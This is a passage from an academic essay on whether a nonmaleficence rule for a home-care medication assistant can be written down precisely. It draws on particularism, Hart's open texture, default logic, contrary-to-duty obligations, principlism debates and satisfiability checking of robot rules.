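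Jackson, Pettit and Smith seem right that speakers respond to some pattern in the facts. But their conclusion is weaker than what a programmer needs, because a hand-written rule has to state the pattern in words. Native speakers follow patterns of grammar that linguists still can't write down in full, and the pattern in people's judgements of harm may be just as tangled.

### Why the facts don't supply a finite rule

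Both sides of this dispute usually accept supervenience, the claim that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some fact. If giving one dose is wrong and giving another isn't, the two must differ in something else, such as the patient, her wishes or the drug. This suggests that somebody could describe every possible situation completely and attach a verdict to each description, so that a program would only have to look up the answer.

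The table would have 1,048,576 rows with 20 yes-or-no facts, and more than a quadrillion with 50. Supervenience guarantees only that identical rows get the same verdict, not which verdict they get, so somebody has to make a moral judgement for every row. Pigden argues in his review that a statement linking certain facts to a moral verdict may be true, perhaps even necessarily true, but it isn't a truth of logic, so supervenience doesn't threaten Hume's Law.

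Supervenience also concerns all the facts, not just the recorded ones. A table based on the assistant's record would give the same verdict for two evenings even if the patient had started an unrecorded antibiotic before one of them.

A usable rule has to ignore nearly everything and rely on a few conditions.

### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy thinks morality may not allow this. He is the best-known defender of particularism, the view that moral judgement doesn't depend on a supply of principles. He bases it on holism about reasons, the view that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it, or not count at all, in another. He develops this view in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). In one of his non-moral examples, the fact that a thing looks red is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if I know I have taken a drug that makes blue things look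 red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue. In a moral example, if I have borrowed a book from you, that is a reason to return it to you, unless I find out you stole it from the library.

The draft rule treats oversight as a point in favour of every action. This is reasonable for a dose of warfarin, but when the assistant helps the patient wash, a nurse watching by video may be a reason to stop. Similarly, the fact that a tablet slows clotting is a reason to give it on most evenings but a reason to withhold it on the evening before an operation. If every feature can count for an action in one case and against it in another, any short list of conditions may fail in a new case.

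Ross's view suggests looking for a more basic feature. The reason for giving the tablet is that it prevents a stroke, not that it slows clotting. Preventing a stroke still counts in favour of giving the tablet before an operation, even though the danger of bleeding then outweighs it. Ross held that each basic duty always counts in the same direction, so the injury an act does to someone counts against it even when the act is right.

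Nonmaleficence is a good candidate for such a constant. It is hard to think of a case where harming a patient in itself counts in favour of a treatment, though some people would say that a guilty person's suffering counts in favour of a punishment. But the principle may seem plausible partly because "harm" is a thick term, one that evaluates as well as describes. When an injury doesn't seem to count against an act, as with a surgeon's incision, people tend not to call it harm. The principle then has no exceptions, but only because people have already excluded them in deciding what counts as harm.

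Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge defend principles differently in *Principled Ethics* (2006), arguing that holism is compatible with them because a principle can specify when a reason stops counting. "Having borrowed a book is a reason to return it to the lender, unless the lender stole it" is a general principle, even though whether borrowing counts as a reason depends on the circumstances. If nobody knows all the exceptions, one can hedge the principle so that borrowing the book is a reason to return it unless some other feature of the situation explains why it isn't.

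Given a record of who stole what, a program can apply the version about theft, but it needs help with the hedged version because whether some other feature explains the reason away is a moral question. McKeever and Ridge hope that people can gradually replace such hedges with explicit conditions. This seems the right aim for a rule-writer, but it requires ongoing work, with no set date for completing the list of conditions.

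### Cases nobody has decided yet

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a practical reason to expect such lists to stay unfinished. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he considers a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a toy car with an electric motor. Every general word, such as "vehicle", has clear cases and borderline cases that existing usage doesn't settle. Hart calls this "open texture", a phrase he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann.

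Hart traces the problem to two limits on rule-makers. They can't foresee every combination of facts, and they haven't decided what they want in the combinations they didn't foresee. Whoever banned vehicles to keep the park quiet may never have considered how much noise children are allowed to make. Listing engine sizes and numbers of wheels would fix the rule's meaning in advance, but Hart objects that this settles future cases blindly, before anyone knows what is at stake. Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, thought that even the cases Hart considered clear were open to question. He asked whether the ban would apply to a working army truck that some local patriots wanted to put on a pedestal as a war memorial.

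A serious bleed is a clear case of harm. If the patient has become attached to her assistant and the clinic replaces it with a newer model that looks and sounds different, it isn't clear that anyone has harmed her, though Hutler and colleagues would want the catalogue of harms to include her distress. A court can wait until such a question arises and have a judge decide it. A program needs a third answer besides "yes" and "no", like the "hold" from Ahn's gate, that sends the case to a person. It will give that answer only if its rules classify the case as borderline, and the term "borderline" is open-textured too.

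### A claimed proof of impossibility

McDowell, Dancy and Hart give reasons to expect that a full rule for harm would be very hard to write. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims to prove something stronger in a paper dated January of that year, namely that complete specification is impossible wherever harm is defined outside the system. The proof uses information theory. Let O be the true classification of situations as harmful or not, and S the content of a specification. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain one is about whether a randomly chosen situation is harmful. The mutual information I(O; S) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is:

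I(O; S) < H(O)

It rests on two premises:

- The truth about harm is external to the specification, so it contains information that the specification lacks.
- A perfect specification would determine the truth about harm completely, which would make the two quantities equal.

A perfect specification would contradict the first premise, so Young concludes that there is always a gap.

The first premise already assumes the theorem. By definition, I(O; S) equals H(O) − H(O|S), where H(O|S) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the specification. The theorem is therefore true exactly when some uncertainty remains, which is what the premise means by saying that the specification lacks information. Something can be external to a specification without the specification lacking information about it. For example, a railway timetable is external to the phone app that displays it, but the app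 can list every train.

For example, if two of four equally likely situations are harmful, H(O) is 1 bit. A list that gives the right verdict for each situation leaves no uncertainty, so I(O; S) is also 1 bit and there is no gap.

Young gives a further argument, labelled a conjecture, from the ambiguity of the word "harm". Young measures this ambiguity as "semantic entropy", which is 1 bit if half of all people count emotional distress as harm, and about 0.47 bits if nine in ten do. Young reasons that any such ambiguity makes H(O) greater than zero, and that the specification must then fall short. But in the example with four situations, H(O) is greater than zero and the specification is perfect. Disagreement over a word is a problem for a rule-writer, who has to choose a meaning or write a separate rule for each, but it doesn't show that no rule can capture the meaning she chooses.

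Young also suggests testing the inequality by measuring H(O) through people's disagreement over 1,000 medical triage cases. If H(O) were 0.8 bits and a system's predictions captured 0.4 bits, the gap would be 0.4 bits. But disagreement doesn't measure H(O). If people agreed about every case and half of the cases were harmful, H(O) would still be 1 bit. Finding a gap for one system also doesn't show that every system must have one. Young concedes that the proof depends on assumptions about formal systems and external reference that others could challenge.

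The premises imply only that a specification which leaves something out is incomplete. The paper's examples are better than its proof. Young notes that chemotherapy may harm a dying patient but benefit one it could cure, and that designers may add emotional harm to a robot's categories after verifying the robot against the old ones. These examples illustrate holism and open texture well, but like those arguments, they show difficulty rather than impossibility.

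*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a more careful result about a related problem. A reward function gives each outcome a numerical score, and the paper's theorem states conditions under which a safe reward function must contain a great deal of information about the true one. Under those conditions, specifying a safe reward function is difficult but not impossible. One condition is that the true scores of different outcomes are statistically independent, so you can't use one outcome's score to predict another's. This is rarely true in medicine, where a brain bleed is about as bad on one day as on the next. Such similarities let a short rule cover many cases, so the theorem may not apply to the evening dose.

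### Testing what a principle implies

If facts alone don't entail a verdict, a rule-writer can add a moral premise and state it separately from the facts. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, propose a method for this. They take their principles from ethical theory and use observation only to establish facts. They object to systems that learn values purely from behaviour, because how people behave doesn't show how they ought to behave. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, picked up racist language from Twitter users.

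Their method starts with an action plan, which pairs an act with the agent's reasons for it. A shopper's plan might be: "If I want something in a shop and can get away with stealing it, I will steal it." Kim and colleagues then apply a generalisation principle, which requires the agent to be able to believe rationally that everyone with the same reasons could act in the same way while those reasons still held. The principle and the plan together yield a test proposition:

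It is rational to believe that I could still get away with stealing if everyone stole for these reasons.

The plan is ethical only if this proposition is true. Someone could test it by asking shop owners what they would do if theft became widespread, without asking for their moral opinions. The owners would install more security, so the proposition is false and the theft is unethical.

Kim and colleagues treat other cases in the same way, using two further principles. One requires the agent to choose, among the acts that satisfy the other principles, one that it can rationally believe will maximise expected utility. The other, respect for autonomy, rules out plans that the agent must regard as incompatible with someone else's ethical plans, unless that person has given informed consent.

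| Action plan | Principle | Test proposition | Relevant facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the ambulance's siren whenever it saves time | Generalisation | The siren would still save time if every ambulance used it on every trip | How other drivers would react |
| Pull into traffic without waiting for a gap | Utility | No other permissible act has higher expected utility | What drivers in that place expect |
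| Brake hard for a pedestrian with a car close behind | Autonomy | Braking is compatible with the other driver's plans | Whether a collision is avoidable |

The autonomy principle applies to the patient who refuses her warfarin. Suppose the assistant plans to crush the tablet into her yoghurt, while she plans to take no tablet if she has decided against it. The two plans can't both succeed, and the reasons for both may apply on the same evening, so hiding the tablet fails the test. A reviewer can check whether she refused and whether she had agreed beforehand to having the tablet hidden.

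The result depends on how one words the plans, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. They describe a man who means to cross the road if no cars are coming, and a bystander who drags him out of the path of a car he hasn't noticed. The bystander doesn't violate the man's autonomy, because the man's plan didn't cover crossing in front of a car. But suppose the patient refuses her tablet only because she wrongly thinks she has already had it. By the same reasoning, her plan doesn't cover an evening when she hasn't had it, so the assistant could force it on her without violating her autonomy, a conclusion many people would reject.

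Nonmaleficence isn't one of the three principles, but Kim and colleagues count serious injury as a violation of autonomy because it interferes with so many of the victim's plans. This works less well for risks. In the braking example, the driver passes the test as long as he can rationally believe that a collision might not happen, even if he thinks it probably will. Giving a full tablet on top of the antibiotic would pass too, since the patient might not bleed. The principle of utility could rule out the full tablet, because half a tablet has the better expected outcome. But somebody would first have to decide how bad a bleed is compared with a stroke, so that test proposition isn't purely factual. And if the assistant has no record of the antibiotic, it may be rational to believe that the full tablet is best.

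Kim and colleagues don't defend their principles in the paper or claim that the list is complete. They also present each principle as a necessary condition only. If T(a) is the test proposition for an action, the bridge rule has this form:

¬Permissible(a) ← ¬T(a)

The draft rule reverses this implication, so that satisfying the conditions entails a favourable verdict. A program that uses Kim and colleagues' form of rule can block a dose and give the reason, but passing the test doesn't establish that a dose is permissible.

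A rule-writer could use the same method for nonmaleficence by explicitly stating a moral premise, such as that nobody should give a patient a medicine if similar patients do worse with it than without it. The test proposition for tonight would be ¬Harms(d) in the interventionist sense, which a clinical trial can support or refute. The premise needs a different kind of defence, because someone has to argue that the average result among similar patients is what matters and say which patients count as similar.

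## Why are the implications hard to write?

A rule-writer who is ready to defend the draft rule as a moral premise still has to word it so that a program returns the verdicts she intends. The draft rule has only three conditions, but it needs repeated repairs, most of which create new problems.

### Silence and missing records

The draft rule specifies when an action is nonmaleficent but doesn't classify any other action. Many programs would treat "nonmaleficent" as false for those other actions because they follow the closed-world assumption, the convention that whatever a program can't derive counts as false. This works well for a railway timetable because if no train is listed at noon, there isn't one.

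In *Negation as Failure* (1978), the computer scientist Keith Clark worked out what the convention does to a set of rules. If the draft rule is the only one that leads to Nonmaleficent(a), the program in effect uses this instead:

Nonmaleficent(a) ↔ ¬Harms(a) ∧ Reversible(a) ∧ Overseen(a)

The program treats "if" as "if and only if". Suppose the assistant switches on the hall light at night so that the patient doesn't trip, and nobody is watching. The program classifies this as not nonmaleficent, just as it would classify a poisoning. If the nurse's video link fails at eight in the evening, the program rejects both giving the warfarin and withholding it, because nobody is overseeing either action.

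One repair is to drop the convention for this predicate and write a separate rule for the unfavourable verdict:

¬Nonmaleficent(a) ← Harms(a)

The program can now allow an action, block it, or reach no verdict and leave the decision to a person. It reaches no verdict on the hall light, so someone should probably give the assistant a standing instruction about lights.

The convention does more damage inside the draft rule, where ¬Harms(a) is a condition. Suppose the program can derive harm in only one way:

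Harms(a) ← Gives(a, p, m) ∧ Allergic(p, m)

A doctor prescribes penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it, but the clinic lost the allergy record when it changed software. The program checking the prescription can't derive that the patient is allergic, so it can't derive harm and treats ¬Harms(a) as true. It therefore classes more treatments as harmless when its records contain less about a patient.

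Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz (1991), in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, distinguish two meanings of "not" with an example they credit to John McCarthy, the rule that a school bus may cross the railway if no train is coming. When the driver's view is blocked, the bus may cross if "not" means that the program has failed to show that a train is coming, but has to wait if "not" means that the program has shown that no train is coming.

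| Allergy record | ¬Allergic if failure to prove is enough | ¬Allergic if the program needs proof |
|---|---|---|
| Lists penicillin | False | False |
| Says "no known allergies" | True | True |
| Missing | True | Undetermined |

The rule-writer could require a dated entry showing that somebody asked about allergies, or a log entry showing that the software retrieved both clinics' medicine lists. But she can't demand proof against every possible harm, because nobody could supply it and the assistant would never act. For each predicate, she has to decide whether a fact's absence from the record is good enough evidence that it is false. It usually is for the list of nurses on duty, because the clinic itself decides who is on duty, but not for allergies, because a patient can have one that nobody has discovered. Treating even a "no known allergies" entry as proof is a convention that somebody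 has to defend.

### "And" or "or"

The draft rule also fails when all its inputs are known. Suppose a patient has gangrene in her foot and will die unless a surgeon amputates the foot. The surgeon has approved the amputation, and on the whole it doesn't harm her because it saves her life. But the amputation is irreversible, so it doesn't satisfy the rule, and under the closed-world assumption the program would forbid it.

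Replacing "and" with "or" clears the amputation:

Nonmaleficent(a) ← ¬Harms(a) ∨ Reversible(a) ∨ Overseen(a)

Unfortunately, it also clears a tenfold dose of warfarin that a tired nurse has approved, because any one condition is now enough. Of the eight combinations of inputs, the version with "and" clears one and the version with "or" clears seven. A mixed version clears three:

Nonmaleficent(a) ← ¬Harms(a) ∧ (Reversible(a) ∨ Overseen(a))

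| Action | "And" | "Or" | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving amputation, approved | Not cleared | Cleared | Cleared |
| Tenfold dose, approved | Not cleared | Cleared | Not cleared |
| Switching on the hall light, nobody watching | Not cleared | Cleared | Cleared |

The mixed version gets all three cases right because it accepts either reversibility or oversight as a safeguard. But the amputation and the finger prick for a blood test pass only if Harms(a) means harm on the whole.

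### Exceptions and defaults

Suppose the patient has a severe allergic reaction. The assistant can reach an adrenaline injector, but nobody answers its calls. The injection would probably save her life, but it can't be reversed and nobody is overseeing it, so the mixed rule doesn't allow it. The rule-writer adds an exception for emergencies, then remembers that some patients have refused emergency treatment in writing and adds an exception to the exception. But such a refusal may cover only resuscitation, and the patient may have signed it before she knew about the allergy.

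In *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, Furlan defends the "uncodifiability thesis", which holds that nobody can set out all the exceptions to a moral principle in a finite or reasonable list. Ross's theory seems to avoid this problem, because on Furlan's reading it allows an exception to a duty only when another duty conflicts with it. A rule-writer would then need a short list of duties instead of a long list of circumstances. But she would still have to say which duty takes priority in which circumstances, and that list may also be long.

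Defeasible rules make long lists easier to manage. A defeasible rule is one whose conclusion a program withdraws when a stronger reason or an exception appears. The philosopher John Horty developed a theory of them in *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), using a logic that the computer scientist Raymond Reiter had introduced in 1980. It has three parts: a set of facts, a set of defaults and a priority order among the defaults. A default X → Y means that X is a reason for Y. For the evening dose, there might be two:

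δ₁: Prescribed(d) → Give(d)

δ₂: Interacts(d) → ¬Give(d)

with δ₁ < δ₂, so that δ₂ has priority. The facts trigger a default when they make its premise true. A triggered default loses if a stronger triggered default supports a contrary conclusion, and it also has no effect if something the program has already accepted contradicts its conclusion. On an ordinary evening, the facts trigger only δ₁ and the assistant gives the tablet. If the record lists an interacting antibiotic, they trigger both defaults, δ₂ defeats δ₁, and the assistant holds the dose. With ordinary implications in place of the defaults, the program would derive both Give(d) and ¬Give(d), which is a contradiction.

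The rule-writer can add an exception without changing δ₁. She can also distinguish two ways a reason can fail. *The Logic of Reasons* (Nair and Horty, 2014) illustrates them with a bird called Tweety. Eric tells you that Tweety is a bird, which is a reason to think it can fly. If Rachael tells you that Tweety is a penguin, you have a stronger reason to think it can't, and this rebuts the first. If she tells you instead that Eric can't tell birds from other things, she undercuts the reason you had without giving you any reason to think that Tweety isn't a bird.

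The antibiotic rebuts the reason for giving the tablet, because it is a reason not to give it. If the prescription turns out to belong to another patient with the same name, that undercuts the original reason, since the prescription no longer supports giving this patient the tablet. She may still have a prescription of her own, which the assistant should look for. A single condition such as "unless there is a problem with the prescription" would not distinguish between these cases.

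Someone still has to think of the exceptions when the rules are defaults. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (*Embedded ethics*, 2018) review a system that used similar logic to reconcile "do not lie" with "do not let someone be harmed". They note that it can handle conflicts by accepting exceptions, but that someone has to model every one. The closed-world problem also returns. If no record mentions the antibiotic, the facts don't trigger δ₂, and the assistant gives the tablet by default.

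A default gives way readily, but it is firm in the same sense as a prima facie obligation, which Beauchamp says only a conflicting obligation can set aside. He is answering a complaint similar to one a critic might also raise about defaults, that a duty which gives way so readily isn't much of a duty. Nobody can waive δ₁ just because it is inconvenient, though anyone who can edit the priorities can cause it to be overridden.

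### Duties that no priority settles

Sometimes no priority covers the conflict. A rule-writer might hope to leave both duties in the program until somebody decides between them, but Nair and Horty show why this is risky. They start from two plausible principles:

- If you ought to do X, and doing X entails doing Y, you ought to do Y.
- If you ought to do X and ought to do Y, and the two are consistent, you ought to do both.

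Suppose you ought to meet Sam for a drink and also ought not to. By the first principle, you ought to meet Sam or throw him into a canal, since meeting him entails doing one or the other. This duty is consistent with the duty not to meet him, so by the second principle you ought to fulfil both together. You can only do that by throwing him into the canal, so by the first principle you ought to throw him in. A program that used both principles could therefore derive an unrelated duty, such as flooding the kitchen, from any conflict over the warfarin.

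Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, avoid this by having the program return a list of permissible options. GRACE, a design for controlling AI agents, adapts Horty's defaults. A "moral module" works out which types of action are permissible, the agent picks one and chooses how to carry it out, and a guard checks the result before it takes effect. A "moral advisor", such as a supervisor or an expert committee, corrects the defaults case by case.

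Their example is an imaginary AI therapy assistant that starts with two defaults:

- δ₁: if information is private, protect it.
- δ₂: if the patient expresses a wish, follow it.

Here δ₂ has priority over δ₁. A depressed patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. Their location is private, so δ₁ prevents the assistant from telling anyone, and it does nothing. The advisor objects that it should have reported the danger, and the moral module adds a third default:

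- δ₃: if harm is foreseeable, report it.

The module gives δ₃ priority over every default that the facts triggered in the criticised case, which here means only δ₁.

Next, the patient sends the same message with a request not to intervene. The facts now trigger all three defaults. δ₃ defeats δ₁, so privacy no longer prevents reporting the danger, but neither δ₃ nor δ₂ has priority over the other. The module therefore permits either reporting the danger or following the patient's wish, and the agent has to choose. The agent decides to call for help, and the guard would block the call if the number weren't an emergency number.

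Jahn and colleagues point out that the agent can estimate how serious the danger is and whether an intervention would succeed. Those estimates matter, but the choice between respecting the wish and calling for help is a moral one, and the design leaves it to the component responsible for effectiveness. Formal Raising instead reports a tie so that a person can decide, although the person might answer too late to help this patient.

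The priority is also missing partly because of the order of the two messages. If the message with the request had come first, the facts would have triggered δ₁ and δ₂, and the advisor's objection would have placed δ₃ above both, leaving no conflict. The advisor can correct this later, but only after noticing that the priority is missing.

Ranking δ₃ above δ₂ seems right for the therapy patient, but it is not obviously the right correction in general. Suppose a patient who understands the danger of a clot refuses her warfarin and asks the home-care assistant not to tell anyone. A stroke is foreseeable, so δ₃ would require the assistant to report her, though many people think a competent adult may keep such a decision private. Because the ranking seems wrong in her case, the rule-writer would have to divide δ₃ into narrower defaults, which again means listing circumstances. Jahn and colleagues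 have so far illustrated the design with scenarios like these and built proof-of-concept versions, and they plan to evaluate a full implementation.

### What to do after a breach

All the rules so far cover what the assistant should do if everything goes as it should. Roderick Chisholm's *Contrary-to-Duty Imperatives and Deontic Logic* (1963) showed that rules for what to do after a breach are hard to combine with these. In his example, a man ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, but if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. The same puzzle can be written for a double dose of warfarin, where O means "it ought to be that", D means that the assistant gives a double dose, and R means that the assistant rings the emergency doctor.

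| Line | Statement | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant ought not to give a double dose. | O(¬D) |
| 2 | It ought to be that, if it gives no double dose, it doesn't ring the doctor. | O(¬R ← ¬D) |
| 3 | If it gives a double dose, it ought to ring the doctor. | O(R) ← D |
| 4 | It gives a double dose. | D |

These four statements are inconsistent in standard deontic logic, the usual logic of "ought", although they seem consistent and a sensible clinic might accept all of them. Lines 1 and 2 entail that the assistant ought not to ring the doctor, and lines 3 and 4 entail that it ought to.

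Giving lines 2 and 3 the same form doesn't help, because one of the clinic's instructions then adds nothing to the other lines. If line 3 becomes O(R ← D), it follows from line 1 alone, since nobody gives a double dose in an ideal world and the implication is vacuously true there. By the same reasoning, it ought to be that the assistant plays the radio if it gives a double dose. If line 2 becomes O(¬R) ← ¬D, it follows vacuously from line 4.

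The trouble arises because "ought" in this logic describes ideal worlds, which contain no overdoses to respond to. Later logicians, among them Bengt Hansson in 1969, used a conditional "ought", which describes the best of the worlds in which the breach has happened. To use it, someone has to rank bad outcomes. For example, an overdose followed by a call to the doctor is better than an overdose followed by silence, and perhaps better than one where the assistant rings the daughter first. A rule-writer who has described only correct behaviour hasn't ranked these outcomes.

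Defaults also avoid the contradiction. Once the double dose is a fact, it contradicts the conclusion of the default against double doses, so that default has no effect. The default about ringing the doctor after a double dose still applies, and the assistant rings. But in this simple version the program can no longer derive that anyone did anything wrong, and Ross's duty of reparation arises from having wronged someone. The rule-writer has to record the breach separately so that the program can apply duties such as telling the patient what happened.

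### Narrowing a principle

Beauchamp and Childress took specification, their procedure for narrowing a general norm, from the philosopher Henry Richardson, who set it out in *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems* (1990). Richardson contrasted it with deducing verdicts from principles and with weighing principles by intuition. He criticised intuitive weighing for "its arbitrariness and lack of rational grounding", in a remark Furlan quotes. The clauses that narrow a norm must be relevant to it, and any act that satisfies the narrower norm, taken strictly, must also satisfy the original norm in the cases the narrower norm covers.

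A clinic could specify "do not harm patients" as "do not give a patient warfarin after she starts an interacting antibiotic until a doctor has checked the dose". If it also narrows its duty to prevent clots to require only the doses this instruction allows, the two duties no longer conflict in this case, and nobody has to decide which outweighs the other. Richardson judges a specification by whether it makes a person's norms as a whole more coherent, so his test can't settle disagreements between people who start with very different norms.

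The philosophers K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert attacked the four-principles approach to bioethics in 1990, when they coined the word "principlism" for it. Annoni (2026), in *Principlism, common morality and the normative independence of biomedical ethics*, sets out their case, including later versions written with Charles Culver. They argue that Mill's principle of utility guides action because it summarizes a theory, which people can consult when the principle is unclear. The four principles have no such theory behind them, so they are only chapter headings for things worth considering. Specification doesn't help, on this view, because two people can narrow the same principle in opposite directions and each claim to have done it properly.

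One clinic might write the duty not to harm as a rule to hold all warfarin until a new blood test, and another as a rule to give half the dose and test later. Both could claim to be avoiding harm, and the principle doesn't determine which rule to use.

This critique is less damaging to nonmaleficence than to the other principles. Gert and his colleagues distinguish moral rules, which everyone can obey towards everyone all the time, from moral ideals, such as relieving suffering, which nobody can pursue for everyone at once. They think nonmaleficence is the only one of the four principles that properly works as a moral rule. This is somewhat encouraging for a rule-writer, because a prohibition can apply to every action an assistant considers, but she still has to work out whether a missed tablet is a harm.

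In the eighth edition of their book, Beauchamp and Childress concede much of the criticism. They say it is unreasonable to expect more than a classification scheme from principles that nobody has yet interpreted and specified. But they reject the claim that beneficence is only an ideal, because even Gert accepts a duty to help a child who collapses in your arms. Annoni adds in their defense that clinicians never start from bare principles, because clinicians already have moral intuitions, shared norms and laws, and they adjust all of these until they fit together.

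Annoni thinks this reply explains where the principles get their content but not why that content has any authority. A physician who narrows respect for autonomy so that she may withhold a diagnosis judges her own case. The makers of a dispenser would do the same if they narrowed "harm" to exclude whatever their product can't detect. Gert and his colleagues test such cases by asking whether people would accept everyone knowing that this kind of conduct is allowed. A manufacturer might not want to tell the public that its dispenser may give warfarin without checking for medicines from other clinics. But where people would disagree, the conduct counts as controversial under this test, and the rule-writer still has to choose.

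### From a principle to a robot's rule

Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, turn specification into a procedure for writing robot rules. They combine it with defeasible rules and work through the example of a robot that helps people dress at home. The procedure has five stages:

1. Choose the principles that matter for this robot in this setting.
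2. Find practical stand-ins for them, match these to what the robot can do, and write preliminary rules.
3. Ask users, carers, lawyers and other people affected what concerns each rule raises.
4. Look for conflicts between principles and decide which matters more in this context.
5. Add exceptions, assess their effects, and return to stage 3 until nobody raises a new concern.

At stage 2, for example, consent stands in for respect for autonomy, and avoiding physical and psychological harm stands in for nonmaleficence. Because the robot can recognise speech and control the curtains, a preliminary rule covers opening them. The rule then grows as follows.

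| Rule | Principles it serves | Principles it sets back |
|---|---|---|
| When the user tells the robot to open the curtains, it opens them | Autonomy | Privacy, if she is undressed |
| unless she is undressed, in which case it keeps them closed and explains why | Privacy, explainability | Autonomy, psychological health |
| unless she is highly distressed, in which case it opens them | Autonomy, psychological health | Privacy |

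Nonmaleficence appears only in the last row, after somebody notices that the refusal itself might upset her. Townsend and colleagues rate this harm as severe and let it override privacy. Other people could reasonably disagree, or suggest that the robot offer her a dressing gown first, but that option is available only if somebody adds it to the rule.

The words in the conditions need judgement too. Somebody has to decide whether a user with one arm in her sleeve is undressed, and how upset she must be to count as "highly distressed". The robot estimates distress from her speech and facial expressions, so if it misses the signs, it won't apply the last exception and the curtains will stay closed.

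A programmer can also lose the rule's meaning while translating it. If she writes the last line as a separate default, Distressed → Open, and gives it the highest priority, the robot would open the curtains whenever a user is distressed, even if the user is undressed and hasn't asked. In the original sentence, "unless" applies only to a user who has asked for open curtains and is undressed, so the default needs all three conditions in its premise.

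Rules that are sensible individually can also be odd in combination. Another of their rules requires the robot to close the curtains when it dresses the user, unless she lives on the third floor or above, presumably because nobody can see in. Suppose she is undressed on the fifth floor. If the curtains are already open, the robot leaves them open, but if they are closed and she calmly asks for daylight, it keeps them closed to protect her privacy. The two rules don't contradict each other here, because the requirement to close the curtains doesn't apply on the fifth floor, but they rest on different assumptions about when privacy is at risk. On a lower floor, they can contradict each other. If the user is undressed and highly distressed, and asks for open curtains while the robot is dressing her, one rule requires it to open them and the other requires it to close them.

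Townsend and colleagues say that applying principles is never mechanical, and they don't claim that their procedure removes judgement. It shows the people involved where each decision occurs, but they haven't tested whether two groups would arrive at the same rules. Deciding when to stop also takes judgement. They suggest stopping when further work no longer increases confidence in the rule, but admit that nobody can be sure of having found every exception. For example, everyone involved may be satisfied with the rule for warfarin even though none of them has thought of St John's wort, a herbal remedy that weakens the drug and that patients can buy without telling any clinic.

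## What can an audit of the rules find?

Suppose a clinic has finished its rules for the evening dose of warfarin and asks an outside auditor to check them before the assistant goes into anyone's home. She might find any of three faults, each of which needs a separate audit. Two of the rules might require opposite things on the same evening. The rules might be sound but depend on a medicine list that leaves out an antibiotic. Or the rules might be consistent and the facts correct, but the program might still clear a dose that no careful nurse would give.

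| Audit | What the auditor checks | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Whether the rules conflict, repeat each other or leave cases without a verdict | Anyone with the rules and a suitable program |
| Inputs | Whether the facts supplied to the rules are true | Someone with access to the patient, the records and the equipment |
| Adequacy | Whether the rules express the principle | People who can defend a moral judgement |

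The adequacy audit takes by far the most work. If the rules use ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the blood test is recent and whether the patient has refused, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of facts. A program can instantly list every pattern that gets no verdict or two opposite verdicts, but someone must also be able to defend the verdict in each pattern. At five minutes per pattern, reviewing them all takes about 85 hours, and an eleventh feature doubles that time.

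An auditor can group the patterns. If the patient has refused the tablet, for example, the other nine features may not matter, and one decision then covers 512 patterns. But deciding that the other features don't matter is itself a moral judgement, and it may be wrong for a patient who refused because she was confused.

### Searching for conflicts and gaps

The most developed audits of logic concern SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements. The rules that Townsend and colleagues wrote for a robot's curtains are an example. A SLEEC rule has the form "when this happens, do that, unless", and often includes a time limit. In *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) translate such rules into logical formulas and give them to a satisfiability checker, a program that looks for a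 sequence of timed events in which all the formulas are true, or proves that there is none.

The checker tests for each kind of fault by searching for a particular kind of sequence. To find out whether a rule is redundant, for example, it searches for a sequence that obeys all the other rules but breaks this one. If there is no such sequence, the rule is redundant.

| Fault | The checker looks for | It is a fault if the sequence | Example from the dressing robot |
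|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | A sequence that triggers the rule and obeys every rule | Doesn't exist | After a request, the robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes and must not open them for 40 |
| Redundancy | A sequence that breaks this rule and obeys the others | Doesn't exist | "Open within 30 minutes" adds nothing if the robot must signal at once and open within 20 minutes of signalling |
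| Over-restriction | A sequence with some desired behaviour that obeys every rule | Doesn't exist | The robot should stay for 30 minutes after a fall, but must call for support within 10 and leave within 15 of calling |
| Insufficiency | A sequence with some unwanted behaviour that obeys every rule | Exists | The rules allow something that somebody has listed as a privacy concern |

Some conflicts arise only at certain times. In another of the examples, one rule forbids the robot from opening the curtains for 30 minutes after a dressed user asks, and a second requires it to open them within 40 minutes of calling for support. If the user asks at the moment of the call, the robot can wait 30 minutes and open them in the last ten. If she asks ten minutes after the call and the curtains are still closed, the ban lasts until the deadline, so the robot must break one of the rules. A person reading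 the two rules could easily miss this conflict.

Some conflicts appear only when three or more rules are combined. Suppose one rule requires a signal whenever there is a request, a second requires the robot to open the curtains within 20 minutes after a signal, and a third forbids opening them for 40 minutes after a request. With any two of these rules, the robot can still respond to some requests without breaking a rule, but with all three it can't respond to any. The dressing robot has 31 rules, so there are 465 pairs and 4,495 triples to consider.

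Feng and colleagues tried the method on nine systems, including the dressing robot, a program that directs patients through an emergency department and a drone that treats diseased trees. Eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist, worked in small teams to write 233 rules, which they then reviewed and agreed on by hand. The rules had 62 problems, about one for every four rules, which is a lot for rules that experts had already discussed. The rule-writers did not build the checker, but they co-authored the paper, so they were not independent of the project.

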